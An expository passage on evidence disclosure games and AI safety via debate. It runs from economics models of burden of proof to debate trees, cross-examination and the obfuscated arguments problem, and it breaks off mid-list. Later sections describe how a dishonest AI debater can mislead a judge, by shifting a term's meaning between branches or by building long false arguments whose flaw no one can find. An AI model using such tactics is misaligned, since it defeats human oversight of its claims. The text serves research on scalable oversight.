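A debater who wants to replace the false claim s′ with the true claim s needs only one piece of evidence, which both refutes s′ and meets the burden of proof for s. If refutability holds and the judge believes claims unless someone refutes them, she learns the true state in every equilibrium.

To see why, suppose the true state is s but the judge would end up believing something else. Some debater would rather she believed s, and he gets a turn. Let s″ be the false claim she accepts when his turn comes. Whoever claimed s″ had to rule out every state with strictly less evidence, but nobody can rule out s, because it is true. So M(s) is not a proper subset of M(s″). By refutability, the debater has a piece of evidence that refutes s″ and meets the burden of proof for s. If he shows it and claims s, nobody can refute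 him afterwards, and the judge believes s. He prefers this outcome, so the debaters were not in equilibrium.

Lipman shows that refutability holds if a state consists of several signals and any debater can show a fixed number of them. The delivery dispute meets this condition if Alice and Bob can each show any one of the 99 notes. Two different records must disagree about at least one delivery, and the note for that delivery refutes the wrong record. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict on whether most deliveries were on time, whereas the judge learnt almost nothing when Alice was the only sender and could only show a note.

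Refutability fails if the debaters have the same evidence in two different states. No procedure could distinguish those states, because the debaters would have the same options and preferences in both. Refutability also fails in the audition with time for only one piece of music, because no single piece rules out both kinds of specialist. The set B(a) is therefore empty, and nobody can meet the burden of proof for the claim that she plays both.

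### Claims first, evidence afterwards

Bull and Watson give an example in which no static mechanism works but a simple dynamic one does. There are three states and two players who both know the state. Player 1 has no evidence. Player 2, like the insurance claimant, must show exactly one document and has only Q in state X, only R in state Z, and both in state Y. The outcome is either "high", which player 1 always wants, or "low", which player 2 always wants. The judge wants the high outcome in X and Z and the low one in Y.

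A dispute between a tenant and a landlord fits this description. The landlord is supposed to have a fire certificate (Q) and an electrical certificate (R), and he owes the tenant compensation if either is missing. The tenant (player 1) wants compensation in every state. The landlord can hand only one certificate to the court.

Suppose both parties submit everything at once. By the weak revelation result, the court can restrict itself to mechanisms in which each party truthfully reports the state and the landlord adds a certificate. Suppose he submits the fire certificate in state Y. Now consider the case where the tenant reports state X, in which the landlord has only the fire certificate, while the landlord reports state Y, in which he has both, and shows the fire certificate. If the state is Y, the tenant is lying, and the court must refuse compensation or the tenant would gain from the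 lie. If the state is X, the landlord is lying, and the court must award compensation or the landlord would gain. The court cannot tell which of the two states is the true one. If the landlord instead submits the electrical certificate in state Y, the same problem arises with state Z.

In Bull and Watson's dynamic mechanism, the tenant first either says that the landlord has both certificates or names one as missing. The landlord then chooses which certificate to show. The tenant gets compensation only if he named a certificate and the landlord doesn't show it. A tenant whose landlord has both certificates cannot win by lying, and a landlord who lacks one cannot produce it. If they had to choose at the same time, a landlord with both certificates would have to guess which one the tenant would call missing, and he would lose half the time.

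The club can run its audition in the same way. Suppose it finds a rival who knows what the applicant can play and wants the club to reject her. The rival names a style, and the applicant has to play a piece in that style. If she plays only blues or only classical music, he names the other style, so only a player who knows both passes. This works even though refutability fails, but the club has to know what each of them wants, because an applicant who didn't want the job could refuse to play.

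Bull and Watson prove in their Theorem 5 that under normality a static mechanism can implement any outcome rule that a dynamic mechanism can. The judge asks all the senders for their types and maximal evidence, then works out what the dynamic mechanism would have produced for those types. As in the strong revelation result, a sender who can pose as type t in the static mechanism could already have copied t's moves in the dynamic one. This argument fails for the landlord with two certificates. His best strategy is to show whichever certificate the tenant calls missing, and he cannot prove with one certificate that he has both.

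Without normality, the judge may need a dynamic mechanism, but Theorem 6 shows that three stages are enough to implement any rule that a dynamic mechanism can implement. The senders privately report their types, the judge sends each of them a private message, and they all show their evidence at the same time. If every sender knows the state, the judge can leave out her messages and let the senders report in public. Claims may have to come before evidence, but no sender has to see another's evidence before choosing his own, because the judge can ask each of them for what he would have shown at his turn in a longer procedure and work out the result herself. Bull and Watson compare this with a trial, in which the parties make opening statements and then present their evidence.

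Both theorems assume that showing evidence does not itself lower a sender's payoff and that each sender shows evidence only once. They also guarantee only that the mechanism has at least one equilibrium with the right outcomes. Lipman's result for "believe unless refuted" is stronger in this respect, because it covers every equilibrium.

### Debates without claims

So far the senders could say what they liked and back it up with evidence. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied debaters who can only present evidence. A judge has to decide a question with five aspects, each supporting one of two sides, and wants to choose the side that at least three aspects support. The debaters know which side each aspect supports. They cannot lie, and each can present only aspects that favour their own side.

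Suppose a judge wants to know whether most of five deliveries were on time. Alice can show notes for the deliveries that were on time, and Bob can show notes for those that were late. If there were time for three notes, the judge could ask Alice for three. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two and compare three procedures, looking in each for the rule that leads to the fewest wrong verdicts across the 32 possible states.

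| Procedure | Wrong verdicts under the best rule |
|---|---|
| Alice shows two notes | 4 of 32 |
| Alice and Bob each show one note at the same time | 5 of 32 |
| Alice shows one note, then Bob replies with one | 3 of 32 |

When only Alice speaks, the best rule divides the deliveries into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires both notes to come from the same group. If three or more deliveries were on time, at least two of them must be in the same group, so Alice always wins when she should. She wins wrongly in only four states, those in which the only deliveries on time were 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. If the rule accepted any two notes, she would win wrongly in all ten states in which exactly two deliveries were on time.

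Adding Bob leads to more wrong verdicts if he has to choose his note without seeing Alice's. In the best simultaneous debate that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the deliveries are arranged in a circle, and Bob wins if his note is for a delivery next to the one Alice chose. In ten of the 32 states, neither of them has a winning choice and the result is effectively a coin toss, which is equivalent to five wrong verdicts.

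When Bob replies to Alice, the best rule looks odd at first:

| Alice shows that this delivery was on time | Bob wins only if he shows that one of these was late |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The judge treats Alice's note as a claim about more than one delivery. If she shows delivery 2, the judge takes her to be claiming that 2, 3 and 5 were all on time, and Bob can refute this by showing that 3 or 5 was late. There are ten possible sets of three deliveries and only five notes, so Alice cannot make a separate claim for each set. Lipman explains that three of the notes stand for one set each and the other two stand for three sets each. The note for delivery 1, for instance, stands for "1, 2 and one more", which Bob can refute only by showing that 2 was late. Together, the five notes cover nine of the ten sets. Alice loses wrongly if only 1, 3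 and 5 were on time, and she wins wrongly if only 1 and 2 were, or only 3 and 4.

Bob's note is more useful when he speaks second because he can choose one that contradicts what Alice's note implies. Glazer and Rubinstein point out that if Alice could list her three deliveries in words, Bob could refute any false list with a single note and the judge would never make a mistake. The debaters know everything and hold a note for every delivery, so the three wrong verdicts result from having no claims to refute.

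Under the best rule, the same two notes can also lead to different verdicts depending on who shows which. If Alice shows delivery 1, Bob can win with delivery 2, but if she shows delivery 2, he can't win with delivery 1, although each note proves as much as the other. Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people judge replies in a similar way, and tested this on students at Tel Aviv University. They asked 38 students to argue that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students could reply with evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, and half chose Manila. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of 62 other students chose Brussels. In a third question, about five reports comparing two television channels, 69 percent of 58 students thought that Wednesday's report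 was a better answer to Tuesday's than Thursday's was.

These were small surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the subject needs more experiments. They suggest that the students' answers need not be a fallacy, because even under the best debate rules, the strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers.

### Silent opponents and missing proof

All these results rely on an opponent who wants to correct a false claim. In the lawsuit, suppose an insurer will pay the damages and the defendant's lawyer wants a high award as a favour to the plaintiff. The plaintiff's lawyer can then claim $1,000, and nobody will disprove it.

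Interests can also conflict on one question but not on another. Suppose a shipment arrived damaged, and the judge has to decide whether the supplier, the customer or the carrier was at fault. Alice speaks for the supplier and Bob for the customer, and each only wants to keep the blame off their own client. If the supplier was at fault, Alice will blame the carrier. Bob could refute her, but his client is safe either way, so he has no reason to. The judge needs someone to speak for the carrier as well, so that any wrong verdict harms someone who has a reason to correct it.

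The opponent also needs the right evidence, and a single gap in it can lead the judge to large errors. Suppose the defendant's lawyer can disprove any false figure except $1,000. If the judge still believes every figure he doesn't disprove, the plaintiff's lawyer will always claim $1,000. If the judge refuses to believe that figure, she gets the other 999 cases right, but a plaintiff who lost $1,000 gets only $1, because the defendant's lawyer can disprove every lower figure and name $1 himself.

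No other procedure can avoid this choice. When the damages are $1,000, the defendant's lawyer has all the evidence he would have if they were $1, and the plaintiff's lawyer has none in either case. Whatever the defendant's lawyer can do to keep the award at $1 when the damages are $1, he can also do when they are $1,000. The judge can solve the problem only if different evidence is available. If the plaintiff's lawyer could prove damages of $1,000 whenever that was the true amount, the judge could use the burden of proof to require him to do so.

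Both lawyers must also know the facts. Suppose the defendant's lawyer can disprove a false claim only nine times out of ten, because he sometimes doesn't know the true figure. If the plaintiff's lawyer falsely claims $1,000, he can expect

0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $100.90.

Anyone with damages of $100 or less should therefore claim $1,000. The judge could deter this with a $111 fine for each claim the defendant's lawyer disproves. The same problem arises in AI debate when a refutation exists but the opponent cannot find it.

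A fine would increase the penalty for honest mistakes, though, and the procedure already treats a small error the same way as a large lie. If the damages are $400 and the plaintiff's lawyer sincerely believes they are $410, the defendant's lawyer can disprove $410, name $1, and win.

### Senders who know different things

In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) consider players who each know only their own type. The players simultaneously and publicly disclose evidence about themselves, then choose their actions. No player can refute another's disclosures, so the others have to rely on suspicion, as the buyer did when only one seller spoke.

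Hagenbach and colleagues ask when everyone will reveal everything. A type t *wants to masquerade* as another type if he does better when the others mistake him for that type than when they know he is t. A *worst-case type* of a set is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. In the market for a product of unknown quality, every seller wants buyers to think his quality is higher than it is, so the worst-case type of any set is the seller with the lowest quality. An *evidence base* gives each type a different message, such that he is a worst-case type of the set of types who could have sent it. Sellers have an evidence base if each can prove that his quality is at least its true level.

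Hagenbach and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if two conditions hold for every player:

- The set of types that any message proves has a worst-case type.
- The player has an evidence base.

This version of the theorem applies to equilibria in which the other players attribute any unexpected message to a single type. The first condition is needed to ensure that there is always a suitable type to attribute it to. That condition holds automatically if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to be mistaken for the next. In that case, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if every player has an evidence base, whatever the players believe after an unexpected message.

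An evidence base can exist without normality. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with three types that fits a language school with three levels. Each student wants to be in the class one level above his own, but not two levels above, where he would understand nothing. A student can prove that he doesn't belong to one of the other two levels, but not to both, so the evidence is not normal. But a level 3 student can prove that he is not level 2, and a level 2 student can prove that he is not level 1. Each has ruled out the only type who would want to pose as him. A level 1 student needs no proof, because nobody wants to pose as him, so the school can place everyone correctly.

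The conditions cover a parliament in which members and outside experts hold different pieces of evidence about a proposal. Suppose that their information is independent and that good news from any of them makes the proposal more attractive to everyone, though not equally. Hagenbach and colleagues show that if each can prove what he knows, a debate before a majority vote has an equilibrium in which they all disclose everything. But this is only one equilibrium, and it depends on how the others interpret silence. Under "believe unless refuted", the judge doesn't have to interpret silence.

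Suspicion fails when the judge doesn't know which bias to suspect. Hagenbach and colleagues describe a sender with a hidden bias. Suppose a minister's adviser has a study that supports either policy A or policy B, and she privately favours one of them. She can show the study or withhold it, but she cannot prove which policy she favours. The minister wants to follow the study. An adviser who favours A but has a study for B would like to pass for one with a study for A, and an adviser who favours B but has a study for A would like the reverse. Each wants to masquerade as the other, so their incentives form a cycle.

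If the adviser shows no study, the minister cannot find a worst-case type to suspect, because whichever type she picks, some other type would have stayed silent in the hope of passing for it. She can still enforce full disclosure by answering silence with neither policy. This works only if the minister likes adopting neither at least as much as picking one at random, and the adviser dislikes it even more than the policy she opposes. If the adviser had to show her study, full disclosure would be guaranteed, so giving a sender one more option can make full disclosure impossible, though additional messages never do this when there are no cycles.

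The minister could also ask a second adviser who has the same study and is known to favour the opposite policy. She wouldn't need to know which adviser favoured which policy, because one of them would want to show her the study whatever it supported.

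## Argument trees and locally checkable steps

In the disputes so far, a single item was enough to expose a false claim, such as a delivery note that contradicts a false list or a disproof of a false figure. For many claims, no such item exists. If an AI system recommends a site for a new hospital, no record states that the site is wrong, and the case for the recommendation may be longer than anyone can read. In AI debate, the debaters therefore build the refutation themselves by narrowing a large disagreement down to a small one that the judge can settle.

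### One path through the tree

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

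All the points and counterpoints the debaters could make form a tree. The question is the root, each branch is something a debater could say next, and a debate follows one path from the root to an end point. A full justification of an answer may involve the whole tree, which is far too large to show to anyone. The judge sees one path and decides who is right at the end of it. She learns something about the rest of the tree because each debater took the best branch he could find at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players and learn from it which opening moves were good, although she couldn't have evaluated them herself.

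A debater has to stay on the path. If Alice answered "Bali" by proposing Hawaii, she would lose, because she would have left Bob's reply to Alaska unanswered. How informative the path is also depends on how good the debaters are. If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, the debate would have ended with Alice's objection and the judge would have chosen Alaska.

### "There is" and "for every"

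Suppose Alice claims that there is a day in June on which all 300 employees of a firm are free for a meeting. A judge who checked this alone might have to read 9,000 diary entries. In a debate, Alice names a day, Bob names an employee, and the judge reads that employee's diary for that day. Write H(x, y) = 1 if employee y is free on day x. Alice's claim is then

there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) = 1.

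If the claim is true, Alice names a day that suits everyone, so anyone Bob names will be free. If it is false, someone is busy on whatever day she names, and Bob names that person. In both cases, the judge only has to check one diary entry, that of the person Bob named on the day Alice chose.

The order of the moves matters. If Bob had to name an employee before Alice named a day, she could win whenever each employee had some free day, even if no day suited them all. Further moves allow more complicated claims. For example, Alice might say that anyone who is busy can send a colleague. She would then name the colleague after hearing Bob's objection, which would add another "there is" to her claim.

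Irving and colleagues match the number of moves to the classes computer scientists use to rank problems by difficulty. Their judge is a program that runs in *polynomial* time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube.

| Moves | What the debate can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
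| 1 | There is an x that passes the judge's check | NP |
| 2 | There is an x that passes the check for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | There is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃, and so on | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues prove that, for any question in this class, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows that every such question can be written in the form shown in the last row of the table. In the debate, Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices.

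One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks which half to examine next.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for its halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
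| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Bob can always pick a false half. At each split, the judge only has to check an addition. For the primes below 2^100, the debate takes 100 splits, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps.

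The same halving works for a long computation. Alice states the contents of the computer's memory at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed a million steps down to one. PSPACE's memory limit matters because the judge has to read a complete description of the memory at each point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) show that the judge's work in such a debate grows roughly as S log T for a computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory.

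Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. They don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, and their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. They use the theorem to suggest that a weak judge need not limit the system.

### Aggregators, trees and leaves

In the prime-counting debate, Alice splits a claim and Bob picks a part. Li and colleagues give exact definitions for debates of this kind. They write L(x) for the correct answer to a yes-or-no question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A *one-step decomposition* replaces x by q sub-questions y = (y₁, …, y_q). An *aggregator* M is an algorithm that takes the question x, the sub-questions y and a list of answers z = (z₁, …, z_q), and returns an answer to x. For every decomposition that it accepts, it must satisfy

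M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

So correct answers to the sub-questions must always produce the correct answer to the question. The aggregator may also reject a decomposition, in which case it returns no answer for any value of z. A debater loses at once if the aggregator rejects their decomposition. All parties agree on the aggregator before the debate starts.

A *decomposition tree* of depth d and width q for the question x has these properties:

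- The root, at level d, is x.
- Every question above level 0 has q sub-questions one level down, and the aggregator turns their correct answers into its own correct answer.
- Every question at level 0 is a *leaf*, which the judge can answer with a single query to human judgment.

If each question splits into q sub-questions over d levels, the full tree has q^d leaves, which is a million when q = 10 and d = 6. A debate reaches only one of those leaves, and Alice answers 60 sub-questions along the way, ten at each of six levels. Nobody has to write out the tree beforehand, because Alice only needs to split the questions Bob picks.

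Such a debate works only if the split is valid, the judge can assess each step on its own, and she can answer the questions at the leaves of the tree.

A split can look reasonable but be invalid, so that the judge answers every leaf correctly and still reaches the wrong verdict. Suppose the supplier's 99 deliveries were spread over nine months, 11 in each. Alice proposes to show that most deliveries were on time by showing that most were on time in most months. If 6 of the 11 were on time in each of five months and none were in the other four, her test succeeds even though only 30 of the 99 deliveries were on time.

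A valid split is to ask how many deliveries were on time in each month and add the nine answers. (Li and colleagues' definition allows only yes-or-no questions, but four of them can give a monthly count from 0 to 11, one for each binary digit.) Alice states the nine monthly counts, Bob picks a month, Alice marks each of its 11 deliveries as on time or late, and Bob picks one delivery for the judge to check. Alice writes 20 entries instead of the 99 in her full list.

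The second requirement is that each step be *locally checkable*, meaning that the judge can tell whether it is correct from a small part of the argument. She can check "Delivery 17 was on time" by reading one note, but to check "This list leaves out no deliveries" she would have to compare the whole list with the whole file. If the notes carry serial numbers, the second claim becomes checkable too, because Bob can point to a missing number. Li and colleagues require that a human can easily verify that a split is valid, and they let the aggregator reject correct splits that are hard to verify.

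Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat an argument as the written record of a computation. They measure how local a step is by counting its relevant entries, which are the entries in the record that the computation reads to carry out the step. For an ordinary step, this number is small and does not grow with the length of the record. For a step that puts a question to a human, it can be as large as the length of the question.

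The third requirement is that the judge can answer the question at each leaf. A tree does not help her if its leaves depend on whether a driver meant to be late and she cannot tell. The definitions also assume that her answers are correct, although real judgments are noisy.

### Checking a circuit at one gate

Circuits meet all three requirements, which makes them a good test case. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs a single 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use a debate about a circuit to work out how much a judge has to read.

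Take three deliveries, and write 1 for late and 0 for on time. The circuit in the table below gives 1 if most of them were late. Alice, who still speaks for the supplier, claims that it gives 0. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate.
2. Bob names one gate.
3. The judge reads the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. She rejects Alice's claim if the value doesn't follow from the inputs, or if Bob has named the final gate and Alice wrote a 1 there. Otherwise she accepts it.

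Suppose that deliveries 1 and 3 were late, so Alice's claim is false. She might fill in the values like this:

| Gate | Inputs | True value | Alice writes | Does her value follow from her inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivery 1 AND delivery 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Delivery 1 OR delivery 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | Delivery 3 AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 (final) | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

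Three of Alice's values are false, but Bob wins only if he names gate 2. If he names gate 4, the judge sees that 0 OR 0 is 0 and accepts Alice's claim. Bob has to find the step that went wrong, which is harder than knowing that the conclusion is false.

Such a step always exists when the claim is false and Alice writes 0 at the final gate. If we go through the gates from the inputs upwards, the first false value we reach is at a gate whose inputs are all correct, so it can't follow from them. Alice's only other option when the claim is false is to fill in every value correctly, ending in a 1, which leaves Bob no faulty step to name. The extra rule about the final gate deals with this case. If her claim is true and she fills in every value correctly, no step Bob names can defeat her.

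For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate Bob has named, one bit for its value and two for its inputs, so

bits read = log₂ s + 3.

Bob doesn't need an extra bit to accept the record, since he can name any correct gate. With four gates the judge reads five bits, which is worse than reading all three delivery notes. But the number of bits grows slowly as gates are added. The judge reads 13 bits for a circuit with 1,024 gates, which is more than enough to count 99 deliveries, and 23 bits for a million gates. Reading 13 bits is also an improvement on the debate in which Alice listed all 99 deliveries, where the judge read only one note but also had to go through Alice's list to see whether it added up to a majority.

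Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also describe a debate in which nobody writes down the gates' values. At each gate, starting with the final one, the debater who has to justify the claimed value points to one of the gate's inputs. In the example, Bob says that gate 4 is 1 and points to gate 3. Alice says that gate 3 is 0 and points to gate 2. Bob points to delivery 1, and the judge reads the note, which records a late delivery. The judge has then read three choices and one note. In general, the judge reads one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on its longest path.

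This saves Alice a lot of writing, but it works well only for shallow circuits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if Alice writes out every value.

### How little the judge has to read

The *debate query complexity* of a function is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read, from the input and both debaters' messages, to be certain of deciding correctly. It doesn't measure how much the debaters write or compute.

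Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if a debate can decide a function efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. Their argument applies the circuit debate to the judge's own decision. At the end of an ordinary debate, the judge computes the winner from what the debaters have said. Alice can instead write out this computation gate by gate, and Bob can challenge one gate, so the judge no longer has to read the whole debate or compute the winner herself. Repeating this step doesn't reduce the reading any further.

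The converse also holds. A judge who reads only about log n bits can look at no more than a polynomial number of places, whatever the debaters write. The debaters can leave out the rounds she would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The functions that debate can decide when the judge reads only about log n bits are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE in which the computer also receives a note of polynomial length that depends only on the question's length.

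If a function depends on all n of its input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For example, whether most of 99 deliveries were late can depend on any one delivery note, so for each note there must be some course of the debate in which the judge reads it. If she reads six bits, choosing each based on the ones before, she can reach at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 different places. With seven she can reach 127, so she needs at least seven. The circuit debate shows that 13 are enough. Reading at random hardly lowers the minimum, since a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

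Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to read only around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Twenty is the logarithm of the input length, but their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. If the judge's computation takes a trillion gates, the bound is 43, which is still tiny but grows with the difficulty of the problem. Whether any efficiently computable function needs much more than the minimum is an open question and probably a hard one. A proof that one of them needs log₂ n + 6 bits for an n-bit input would also show that its circuits have at least 8n gates, and the best such bound that anyone has proved for an explicit function is about 5n.

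These counts are in bits, but a human judge reads sentences. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is closer to that situation because it includes steps that only human judgment can decide. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to the location of a mistake, and the judge checks only that location, so the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

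In one example, a researcher asks an AI system, Alice, to review studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher tells Alice to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomized trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. Alice follows these instructions and records the text that supports each decision. If Bob objects to the exclusion of one study, human raters check only whether that study has the flaw Alice described.

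### Meanings that shift between branches

In the circuit debate, Alice writes down all her values before Bob chooses a gate. In a debate that grows branch by branch, she explains only the part that Bob has picked, and she can fit the explanation to his choice.

Suppose Alice claims that the supplier owes no refund. She splits this into two sub-claims, that every delivery was on time and that no refund is due if every delivery was on time. In fact, every delivery left the warehouse by the promised day, but some reached the customer later, and the contract promises a refund for late arrival. Whether each sub-claim is true depends on what "on time" means:

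| Meaning of "on time" | Every delivery was on time | If so, no refund is due |
|---|---|---|
| Left the warehouse by the promised day | True | False |
| Reached the customer by the promised day | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both sub-claims true, so the argument fails on any consistent reading. But if Bob attacks the claim that every delivery was on time, Alice can say she meant departure, and if he attacks the claim about refunds, she can say she meant arrival. The judge follows only one of these branches, so either way the judge sees Alice defend a true statement.

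Here Bob could ask what "on time" means before he chooses. Asking stops working when an argument contains more vague terms than the judge has time to read about. Vagueness is also hard to avoid when Alice has to describe something too large to write out in full, such as a computer's memory halfway through a long calculation.

Barnes and Christiano introduced a remedy called *cross-examination* in 2020. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes it as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate, asking the opponent whether a proposition is true or false, and bringing the answer back into the debate. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal definition, the debaters and the judge can all question independent copies of either debater, and the copies cannot communicate. This is easy to do with a language model, because the same model can be asked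 the question with the earlier messages removed.

Bob therefore asks a copy of Alice whether "on time" refers to departure or arrival. The copy doesn't know which sub-claim he will attack. If it answers "departure", he attacks the claim about refunds, and if it answers "arrival", he attacks the claim about deliveries. If Alice later gives a different meaning, he shows the judge the copy's answer. Answering at random doesn't help her either, because Bob can ask several copies, and any two that disagree expose her. If five copies each pick a meaning by tossing a coin, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 16.

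Cross-examination holds Alice to one answer, as the written record of the circuit does, but nobody has to write the record. Alice could never list the value of every gate in a circuit with 2^100 gates, but the judge can ask one copy of her for the value of the gate Bob names and other copies for the values of its inputs. The debate works as before as long as the copies answer as if they were reading from the same list.

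Cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger. But cross-examination only makes Alice's answers consistent, so Bob still has to work out which of them is false.

In the 2026 paper on query complexity, "cross-examination" refers more loosely to any debate in which one side writes out a computation and the other points to an error. The paper's circuit debate needs no copies, because writing down the values already commits Alice to them.

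### A refutation as a route through the tree

A decomposition tree can be read as an evidence structure. The state is the set of correct answers to the leaves, and Bob's evidence against a false claim is a path from the root to a leaf that Alice answered wrongly.

Suppose Alice gives a wrong answer to some question in the tree. The rules require that the aggregator produce this same answer from her answers to the sub-questions. If the split is valid, correct answers to all the sub-questions would have produced the correct answer, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d choices he reaches a leaf where the judge's own answer differs from Alice's.

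If Alice's claim is true and she answers every question correctly, no such route exists, and Bob cannot fake one. A route resembles hard evidence in this respect, but which routes exist depends on how Alice splits her claim and answers the questions.

A route proves only that Alice answered one leaf wrongly. The judge rejects the whole claim because someone with a true claim could have answered every question correctly. Alice can therefore lose with a true claim if she answers carelessly, just as the plaintiff lost his $400 by claiming $410. Bob's evidence is also not normal in general, because if Alice has answered a hundred leaves wrongly, he can lead the judge to only one of them. He cannot prove the full extent of her errors, but one wrong leaf is enough to defeat her claim.

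An opponent with unlimited computing power can work out the correct answer to every question in the tree, so when the claim is false he can always find a path to a wrong leaf. The judge can then accept any claim that survives the debate, as she could under "believe unless refuted". An opponent who has to guess may miss the error. In a tree six levels deep with ten branches at each level, Alice can arrange her answers so that only one of the million leaves is wrong. Bob then has to choose the right branch six times in a row, and his chance of doing so at random is one in a million.

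## False arguments whose error nobody can find

A debater can know that a claim is false without knowing which step in the argument for it is wrong. If the argument is long enough, he may never find that step, and a judge who believes whatever nobody refutes will accept the claim. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, named this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a false argument made of many plausible steps, and neither debater, including the one who wrote it, can find the flawed step.

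### Debates between people

The problem came up when people played the AI systems. In late 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI had people who knew physics debate in front of judges who did not, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In one question, the judge had to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

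Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater could dodge objections. The team therefore made the debaters split their arguments into short claims and pursue one claim at a time, and added cross-examination to deal with ambiguous terms. The judge also assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, a rule similar to "believe unless refuted". A dishonest debater could exploit this rule by presenting a very large argument with a small flaw.

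As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. In their published examples, there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim in the tree.

This is fairly weak evidence. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said they had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debates more weight. It points out that obfuscation emerged naturally in them and suggests that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings.

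### A number with hidden factors

Barnes and Christiano's illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found them, but a computer can quickly show that they exist. One way to test whether a number N is prime is to divide 2^(N−1) by N. If N is an odd prime, the remainder is 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although this calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13.

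Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. In a slightly simplified version of the example, she only has to rule out factors up to its square root, because a number that is not prime always has one there. She picks a number X in this range and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows from a test that Alice is wrong, but he doesn't know which claim to attack. If he had a reliable way to choose, he could use it to find the factor, since each correct choice would halve the range and about a thousand choices would leave a single number. In the debate about the primes below 16, Bob could count the primes in each half, but here he would have to find the factor, which is far too hard for him.

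*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example to many ranges. If Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into 100 ranges and claims that each contains no factor, 99 of her claims are true. She can do this easily, without knowing more than Bob.

### The premise that fails

The case for debate as a way to expose false claims rests on three premises:

1. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps is flawed.
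2. Bob can find a flawed step.
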